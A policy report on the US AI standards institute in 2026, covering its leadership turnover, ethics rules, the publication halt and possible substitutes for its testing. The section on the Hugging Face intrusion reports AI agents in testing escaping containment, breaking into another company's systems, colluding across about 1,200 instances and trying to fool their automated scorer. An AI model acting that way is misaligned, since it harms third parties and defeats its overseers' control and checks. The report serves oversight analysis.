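In April 2026, the month the institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Commerce Department chose a new director for it and replaced him within days. The replacement resigned in July. Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the institute's acting head.

### Collin Burns

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. On 23 April, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had picked him and then changed its mind. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. By Mitchell's account, the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The Daily Signal, which published the article, corrected it because it had originally said that Burns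 would leave the institute.

Other outlets reported that Burns was forced out. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign and that the White House had only just realised he used to work for Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, The Hill reported that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic.

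The accounts may well describe the same few days, since a new employee can still be filling in forms on his fourth day, but they differ on who made the decision and why. The department's statement did not mention Anthropic, so the explanation involving the company rests on press reports. The Hill may have been repeating the Post's report.

It is still the more convincing explanation. As Mitchell noted, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". If the White House did learn of Burns's previous job only after he had started, the Commerce Department probably hadn't consulted it properly about a sensitive appointment.

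### Chris Fall

Fall had spent most of his career managing government science, and none of the jobs listed in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) was at an AI company. He held posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Energy Department, where he ran the Office of Science. He then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and as an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary.

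Bennet also wrote that Fall took over "shortly after" the department had restructured the old AI Safety Institute. NIST dates the restructuring to June 2025, ten months before Fall took over. The mistake makes Fall's appointment look like part of the restructuring, when he was a quick replacement for Burns.

The department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July but did not explain it, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had spent the past several weeks reviewing candidates.

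Some evidence supports the official's claim. Fall already worked for the department and took over at very short notice, as a stopgap would. But in April a department spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that he was filling in. Raman had also been in office for less than three weeks when Fall resigned, so any search he led had barely begun. Even if Fall agreed to a short term, that doesn't explain why he left before the department had found a successor.

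His three months as director included the government's block on Anthropic's models and the order to stop publishing model assessments, but no public evidence shows that he resigned over either. The department told Axios it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks", but it had not done so by December.

### Who else left

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the institute had "experienced departures", but it gave no number or names and described only the two directors' departures. The institute doesn't seem to have published a list of who has joined and left, so outsiders can't calculate turnover or tell how many of those who left were technical staff. At an office of 20 to 30 people, three resignations would be 10% to 15% of the workforce.

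Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, now runs Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Paul Christiano, the institute's best-known technical expert, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. He sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

Reports differ on whether Christiano has left the institute. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government job in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) said he had left but was still an adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation, which is best placed to know, said he was still a senior technical adviser at the institute and would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model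 evaluations".

The second half of that promise hurts the institute. *Paul Christiano*, the NIST page that introduced him in 2024, described his job as designing and conducting tests of frontier models. The institute can no longer use him for that work, although a count of resignations might not include him.

The institute has also gained staff. NIST's staff page *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), created in June, lists a research scientist on the institute's Applied Systems team. One page can't show whether hiring has kept up with departures, but it suggests the institute was not only losing staff.

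### Judging a former employer

Someone who has helped build a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be and what a company might leave out of a presentation to officials. Few people outside the companies have this experience, so the institute has good reason to hire people who have worked at them, even though these are the people whose independence the public has most reason to doubt.

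An evaluator could favour a company because they own its shares, have friends there, or hope to work there later. They could do this without falsifying scores, by choosing easier tasks, accepting the company's explanation too quickly, or deciding that a worrying result needs more study before anyone sees it. Rival companies also worry that an official with ties to one developer might see another's unreleased model.

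Christiano's career shows how close these ties can be. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and Financial News reported that he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He gave up a place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic when he joined the institute in 2024. Answering readers' questions in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) said that he had no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and has none now, but that he had signed the company's standard agreement for departing staff, which included a promise not to disparage it. There is no evidence that these ties affected his work, and the institute publicised weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

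Critics might have distrusted Burns even if he had behaved perfectly. In June 2026, while the government was restricting Anthropic's new models, the company said the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported in July. If Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been director then, many people would have dismissed that endorsement, however careful the tests.

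### What the ethics rules cover

Federal law deals with some of these conflicts. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances, or those of an organisation they serve as a director. An official who owns shares in an AI company generally has to sell them (divestment) or stay out of matters that affect their value (recusal).

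A separate ethics regulation covers former employers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of cases in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, although the agency can make an exception. Burns could therefore have taken the job and left Anthropic's cases to a deputy for the first year. That would have been awkward because the institute's most important case in June 2026 concerned Anthropic's models, but he could still have led its work with the other four companies that had signed agreements.

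Section 208 may also explain why Christiano's recusal is so broad. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a bad result for a rival's model could make that stake more valuable. Recusing himself only from OpenAI's tests might therefore not be enough. This is an inference, because the foundation did not give its reasons.

Under cooling-off rules, officials who leave may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Former officials can usually still take a job with a company they tested. A longer ban would make officials less tempted to please a future employer, but it would also put off engineers who want to spend two years in government and then return to industry. Many of the technologists willing to work for government pay want to do this.

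These rules are much better at dealing with shareholdings and named employers, which ethics officials can check, than with friendship or a shared outlook, which they cannot remove.

### The cost of keeping industry people out

An administration could avoid the problem by refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a leading AI company, but it would then have to choose mainly from universities, non-profits and the existing civil service. That is reasonable for a director, since Fall's career suggests that someone can run a scientific office without having trained a frontier model. It is much worse for the test team, which needs to know how developers build these systems.

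It might not end the suspicion either. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes complaints about officials with ties to a non-profit that a major Anthropic investor had funded. AI companies and their backers fund so much of the field that a strict enough rule would also exclude many of its academics.

The administration doesn't seem to have applied a general rule. If the press accounts are right, Burns lost the directorship over a past job at Anthropic, while Christiano kept a government post after joining OpenAI's board. The jobs are different, since a director can't easily stay out of all model evaluations, and Burns had also worked for OpenAI. But the contrast suggests officials were more concerned about ties to one company they were quarrelling with than about industry ties in general. A consistent recusal rule would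 have protected the institute from favouritism towards Anthropic and from the suspicion that the White House wanted a director hostile to the company.

Companies have no such difficulty hiring from the government. Dean Ball, who defended the institute in 2025 and later helped draft the AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News. The article said some observers saw such appointments as an attempt to influence regulation, but it also said Christiano's appointment could make OpenAI safer.

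Critics replying to Christiano's statement were similarly divided. One argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that researchers with ties to OpenAI, including himself, had behaved with less integrity as a result. Another thought it useful for some thoughtful people to work inside powerful institutions, even if they could no longer speak freely in public.

Christiano attributed his move to the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which he put at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these figures rough statements of belief. According to terms quoted in a reply to his statement, OpenAI's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, which the institute cannot do. A higher government salary would not have made up for that difference. Yet Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable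 behavior and results", which is difficult if the people best able to verify them have joined the developers.

### An office with an acting head

Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University and has researched microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. The Senate confirmed him as NIST director on 18 May, and he took office on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director*. Three weeks later he had to take on the institute. He is a serious scientist, but he also runs NIST, which has thousands of employees, so he can give the institute only part of his attention.

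He could remain acting head for a long time. Federal law limits how long an acting official can fill a post that needs Senate confirmation, but the Commerce Department appoints the institute's director itself, so the limit doesn't apply.

Losing two directors seems likely to make recruitment harder, but the effect is uncertain because there are no published figures on applications or refusals. A specialist considering a job at the institute would want to know who will set its priorities next year, and an acting head may hesitate to start a large programme that a successor could cancel. The department's preferred candidates for director also know that Burns lasted days and Fall three months.

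The turnover has not visibly stopped negotiations with companies. On 5 May, 12 days after the news about Burns, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The staff had presumably done most of the negotiating before Fall arrived, which suggests a small office can do a lot without a settled leader. A permanent director would probably matter more in a dispute, for example if a company refused to hand over its next model and someone senior had to press its chief executive.

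The institute's standing in government is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had made the institute's tests one of its main ways of deciding which models represented a step change in capability. But PYMNTS, citing another report, said the White House had not named the institute as a participant in Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities. In *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* (June), Hashim called the institute the most AI-literate part of government but could not tell whether it was helping to draft new technical standards for AI.

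Hashim was writing while Fall was still director, so the vacancy can't have caused that uncertainty. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described several officials involved in AI policy, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had clashed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the report CNA carried in October, about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the institute. If so, Fall shared control almost from the start, and even a permanent successor may have limited authority over an office whose senior officials the White House plans to move onto its own staff.

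## The halt to publication and the move towards the White House in 2026

On 2 June 2026, while Chris Fall was still the institute's director, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security. The order gave other parts of the government the lead in testing models' cyber abilities. A week later, the press reported that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models.

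### The order of 2 June

The section on frontier models in the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts three officials in charge: the treasury secretary, the head of the Pentagon acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the institute.

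The three officials had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials named in the order, none of them from Commerce or NIST.

By the same deadline they had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are still building crosses the threshold. Developers can also give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could allow three and stay within the framework. The order also states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

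The order covered only cyber abilities and did not affect the institute's work on biological and chemical weapons, its standards, its agreements with five companies or its tests of Chinese models. But cyber testing was the institute's best-documented work, and Anthropic's Mythos had made it the most urgent. The institute's only formal input to the new process was through NIST's director, and Arvind Raman did not take up that post until 30 June, nearly halfway through the 60 days.

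The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found large gaps in the plan. The order relied on existing budgets and left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. A presidential memorandum of 5 June assigned related work with industry, possibly including joint testing, to the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center. According to Hindustan Times, the memorandum's section on AI threats left out the institute.

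The institute may still do some of the work in practice. In October, CNA reported that the institute had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not describe the role.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The first sign of greater secrecy came in May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its week-old announcement of testing agreements with the three companies. The link led to an error message and later to the institute's home page. Reuters could not establish why the announcement was removed, though Hindustan Times later attributed the removal to the White House.

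The wider instruction became public on 9 June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. Nobody seems to have published the instruction itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered Chinese models or who could grant exceptions.

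The reported wording suggests a temporary halt. The order's last fixed deadline was 1 August, and officials finished the testing framework that month. But in November ABC News still said the institute had stopped publishing its research. The institute has published assessments of Chinese models since the halt began, but it does not seem to have resumed publishing assessments of American ones.

### Questions from Congress

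On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about the missing reports to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His office made the letter public four days later in a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). ABC News wrote that Congress started asking about the reports in August, but Budd's letter was earlier.

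Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted the NSA and the institute to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that write tests. He also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The more natural reading is that the director decides only which models are covered and the agencies are to share results "as appropriate", but under either reading the institute does not decide when to share them.

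The August date probably refers to a letter that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block on the institute's reports, but his main complaint was about the testing of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had called for the institute to test them for propaganda and censorship, and Khanna cited press reports that its latest assessments no longer included such findings. The Kimi K3 assessment was a preliminary study of cyberattacks, which may explain the omission in that case. Khanna asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

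On 3 August five Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The White House had met its deadline for the framework but had not disclosed its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it.

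It is unclear whether any of these members received an answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not specify which requests, if any, concerned the institute.

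Lofgren may soon be harder to ignore, because Democrats won the House in November and she is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. On 12 November, she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2026). A committee chair can pursue a subpoena, which a member of the minority can't do alone, so the first official account of the halt may come in 2027.

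### The new name, the task force and the transfer

The institute's third name resulted from the order on "super intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST changed its own pages quickly. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), created in 2017, has a modification date of 30 September 2026. The institute was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. Because the order applied across the government, the new name is weak evidence of how officials viewed the institute.

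The changes in who directs AI policy matter more. On 4 October, days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office as the other three leaders. The four answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and none of them comes from the Commerce Department.

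The force is to coordinate federal policy and consult consumers, religious groups and industry. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The report is therefore due in early February 2027. Clayton will presumably need technical advice to write it, and the institute's staff are an obvious source.

Eight days after Trump announced the force, it was reported that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. According to CNA, they were to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, and a White House official argued that the institute's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. No public evidence confirms that the three have moved or identifies them.

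ABC News described a looser arrangement in November, in which the institute's officials would report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages. ABC also called the institute an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. That overstates its independence, because no law has ever protected it from instructions by the secretary or the president.

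An informal arrangement is in some ways worse for accountability than an open transfer. After a transfer, Congress would know which official to question about a missing report. Under the informal arrangement, Raman remains formally responsible, but somebody else may be giving the instructions.

The White House also tried to control who else could test American models. In September Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of a Politico story based on two unnamed people. One of them, a senior American official, said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The request is a likely reason Anthropic decided not to give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic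 declined to comment. UK AISI had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

### The case for secrecy and central control

Some findings are dangerous to publish. If the institute had described the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them, a skilled attacker could have used them against the product's customers. OpenAI fixed them in only one business day, but other weaknesses take much longer. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A detailed report on a model's biology skills could also help a would-be poisoner choose a model and decide what to ask it.

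In 2026 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office took all its public reports off its website, arguing that reports that are harmless individually may be more revealing together. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could similarly combine the institute's reports to learn which unreleased American model was most worth stealing.

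Central control could also make decisions faster. When a model seems dangerous a few days before its release, an official has to decide quickly whether to ask the company to wait. A tester working in the same building can explain how reliable a score is or run another test that afternoon. In June the government blocked two Anthropic models, apparently without involving the institute, so there is a good argument for moving its experts closer to such decisions. But faster decisions don't require keeping results secret, since officials could see them first and publish them later.

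The hope that the White House would bring the institute more prominence and money is plausible but so far unsupported. The June order included no new money, and ABC News reported in November that the institute's allocation was still $10 million. A larger request in the president's next budget would be the first good evidence for it.

### The case against

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the institute's results to please the industry, as critics fear. But officials don't need to alter results if they can choose which reports to publish. The White House has praised American AI companies as a group and quarrelled with Anthropic, so it could have a motive to hide bad news about one company and publicise bad news about another. Even if it did neither, the institute would struggle to prove that it had no political reason for publishing nothing about a particular model.

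Secrecy also hides mistakes. The 2024 report on o1 disclosed that the model had trouble using software tools and that the testers tried to correct for this, so readers could judge how much to trust the scores. An official who receives a one-page classified summary may see none of these details and have nobody outside the government to ask.

Halting publication can do more harm when an office is also losing people, as the Pentagon's testing office shows. Before its reports disappeared, Hegseth had ordered cuts that Military Times put at about 74% of the staff and nearly 80% of the budget. Without the reports, the public can't easily see whether the remaining staff are testing weapons less thoroughly. The institute has also lost staff, though nobody has disclosed how many, and its published work was the best available sign of whether it could still do its job.

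The Pentagon office also had a legal duty to publish its annual reports to Congress, but it removed them from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. A law requiring the institute to publish might therefore not be enough unless somebody can enforce it. Congress can at least point to the Pentagon's legal duty, whereas the institute can stop publishing without breaking any promise.

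Companies and researchers also lose a common reference. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. If an agent books a flight, he said, checking only the final booking may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A tester who learns to catch such mistakes can improve everyone's tests by publishing the method, but a classified report helps only people with clearance.

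Secrecy may also drive customers away. The five senators warned that companies and foreign governments might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" American process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. They were writing about restrictions on access, but publishing test results would at least let customers see why the government had acted.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to the whole approach. He told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a Pentagon official showed that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter for the executive to handle in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He is probably right about the emphasis, although the force's leaders also include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. In September a coalition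 complained to Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do.

### What a redacted or delayed report could preserve

An evaluator can publish its results and methods, which hold most of the public value, while withholding the details that pose most of the danger. The institute and its partners have already done this several times. In 2024 UK AISI published its cyber results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and withheld its biology findings. The ChatGPT Agent flaws became public in September 2025, about two months after the joint work and long after OpenAI had fixed them. The Kimi K3 assessment gave success rates for attacks on browser software without explaining how to carry them out.

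The five senators asked for something similar from the administration, an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". Applied to model tests, the approach might look like this:

| Finding | What the public could read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard test | The score, the model version, the comparison models and how long the testers had | On the day of release |
| Flaw in one product | What an attacker could have done, without the working attack | After the developer has fixed it |
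| Jailbreak that works on several models | How often it succeeded, without its wording | After the developers have had time to respond |
| Help with biological or nuclear weapons | That the test took place, and whether the developer strengthened its safeguards | After release, with the rest in a classified annex |

Outside researchers could not repeat a test if a partial report left out the tasks, and a hospital choosing a product in March gets little help from a report that appears in September. Officials could also redact an embarrassing result and claim they did so for security.

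A fixed rule would reduce that risk. The institute could be required to publish within a set period of a model's release, such as 90 days, unless a named official gave a written reason for waiting. Each report could also list the subjects it left out, and congressional committees with the right clearances could then compare the public version with the full one. The public would receive much less information than under open publication, but far more than it has received about American models since June.

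### Whether the NSA or the Energy Department could do the work

The NSA is the strongest candidate to take over cyber testing. It has specialists who know how real intrusions work, and some of them helped the institute interpret o1's results in 2024. It is also better equipped than a civilian standards agency to guard unreleased models, and the Congressional Research Service warned that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers.

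But the NSA is not an obvious choice to run tests of biology or chemistry, and it rarely explains its work in public. It also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, so it may have reasons to keep a new method of attack secret even when the public would be safer if somebody fixed the flaw. Foreign customers and governments would probably trust its judgment of an American product less than a report from NIST.

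The Energy Department's national laboratories have other strengths, including biologists, very large computers and nuclear knowledge that no company can legally obtain. Contractors run most of them, so their staff are not subject to civil service pay limits, which would make hiring easier. Ten laboratories joined the institute's TRAINS Taskforce in 2024. They could become good evaluators, but they would need to build a team that can draw out the full capabilities of a new frontier model every few months, and somebody would have to coordinate their work.

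CISA can warn the operators of hospitals and power networks, but its main job is defence. The Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws but, according to the Congressional Research Service, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. There is little public evidence of how well any of these agencies tests frontier models, so it is too early to say confidently that one of them could replace the institute.

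The charge of duplication has some basis in cyber testing. The institute's 2026 agreements allow work in classified settings, and the NSA now leads a classified cyber benchmark. Hindustan Times reported that some administration officials were annoyed because the June order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. There is much less overlap in other areas. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed voluntary standards, agreements with companies and coordination of testing among the institute's duties in 2025, and the June order did not assign those general duties to anyone else.

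Some overlap is also useful. In 2024, o1 did better than the upgraded Sonnet on the American institute's cyber challenges but worse on UK AISI's. A government with only one of those results would have had a misleading picture of the two models.

In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton and Kratsios to give the institute the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* shows that they also wanted independent testing capacity at the Energy Department and its laboratories, as well as qualified private testers. Keeping several testers seems a better plan than a transfer. The NSA could run the secret cyber tests and the laboratories could run the nuclear ones, while the institute dealt with the companies, kept the methods consistent and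 published what it safely could.

A full transfer would also cause delays. The five companies signed their agreements with the institute, so another agency might have to negotiate its own. The institute's 20 to 30 employees also might not follow the work, especially those who joined a civilian science agency because they wanted to publish.

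## Private evaluators and company self-policing as a substitute

Private evaluators and the AI companies themselves could also take over the institute's work from government. The best test of that idea so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Private organisations carried out all the main published investigations of the break-in.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

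Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. That July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on the two models got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

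Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and restarted its cyber tests two days later. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that,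 with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. This is a problem for the case for self-policing, because the monitoring worked and staff investigated the alerts but misjudged how serious the problem was.

### The investigators and their access

OpenAI investigated itself and hired advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, separately examined how the agents had behaved.

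Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out their terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including one the company had added. They took no payment. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

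The team significantly revised their report after each return visit. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they received nearly 1,200, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The team would have published a weaker account if OpenAI had not invited them back, and they might not have known it was weaker.

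Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, often because their tasks were impossible. A company that only hid its answer keys would therefore not remove the main reason for the attack.

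The investigation had large gaps. By agreement, it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents got into the systems they attacked, or whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms of the work. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions, and one of these notes concerns how the company had trained and used the research model.

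Nobody could have read all the material in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of it. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 in credits for free. Paying for them would have taken 4% of the institute's annual budget.

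METR had earlier proposed a much fuller inquiry. According to The Decoder, this would trace bad behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. Six days inside OpenAI produced a valuable account of what the agents did, but the public still has only the company's word on whether it has fixed the problem.

No public document seems to show that the institute took part in these investigations. It may have helped privately, and its silence is only weak evidence that it didn't, because it has published almost nothing about American models since June. Its agreement with OpenAI focuses on models that the company releases, so the institute may never have had a reason to see the research model. The case therefore shows a weakness in the institute's existing arrangements as well as in self-policing.

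### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some coverage calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

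- monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

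The promise about training is an advance because the accord's controls should apply to OpenAI's research model, which a test shortly before release would have missed.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. In June OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, as its designers intended, but the staff then let the test continue. An auditor who checked only the tool might have approved it.

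On 3 December administration officials and the companies agreed some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

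The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might be expected to apply. The first deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will keep to the timetable.

It is also unclear who outside the companies will check their compliance. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce the promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He has since created the Super Intelligence Force, but in November ABC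 News reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the accord. Under the December timetable, each company's own board committee reviews its compliance.

The published terms also do not define an independent auditor or specify what the auditor may see. They do not require anyone to send the findings to the government or the public, and they set no consequence for a bad report.

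The accord and the institute's testing agreements also cover different sets of companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no testing agreement with the institute. Microsoft, one of the five companies with testing agreements, did not sign the accord. If the accord replaced the institute, the government would gain promises from Meta and Nvidia but lose its arrangement for testing Microsoft's models.

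Supporters can fairly describe the accord as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start", and the text leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later. House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus on legislation was "elusive", so voluntary steps may be all that is available for some time.

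Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball also reported a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. A court could compel OpenAI to hand over documents that METR and Redwood had no right to demand, but it would act after the harm and would need its own experts to explain the documents.

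### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a stronger form of outside checking, in which "embedded" evaluators from outside an AI company would work inside it. He committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

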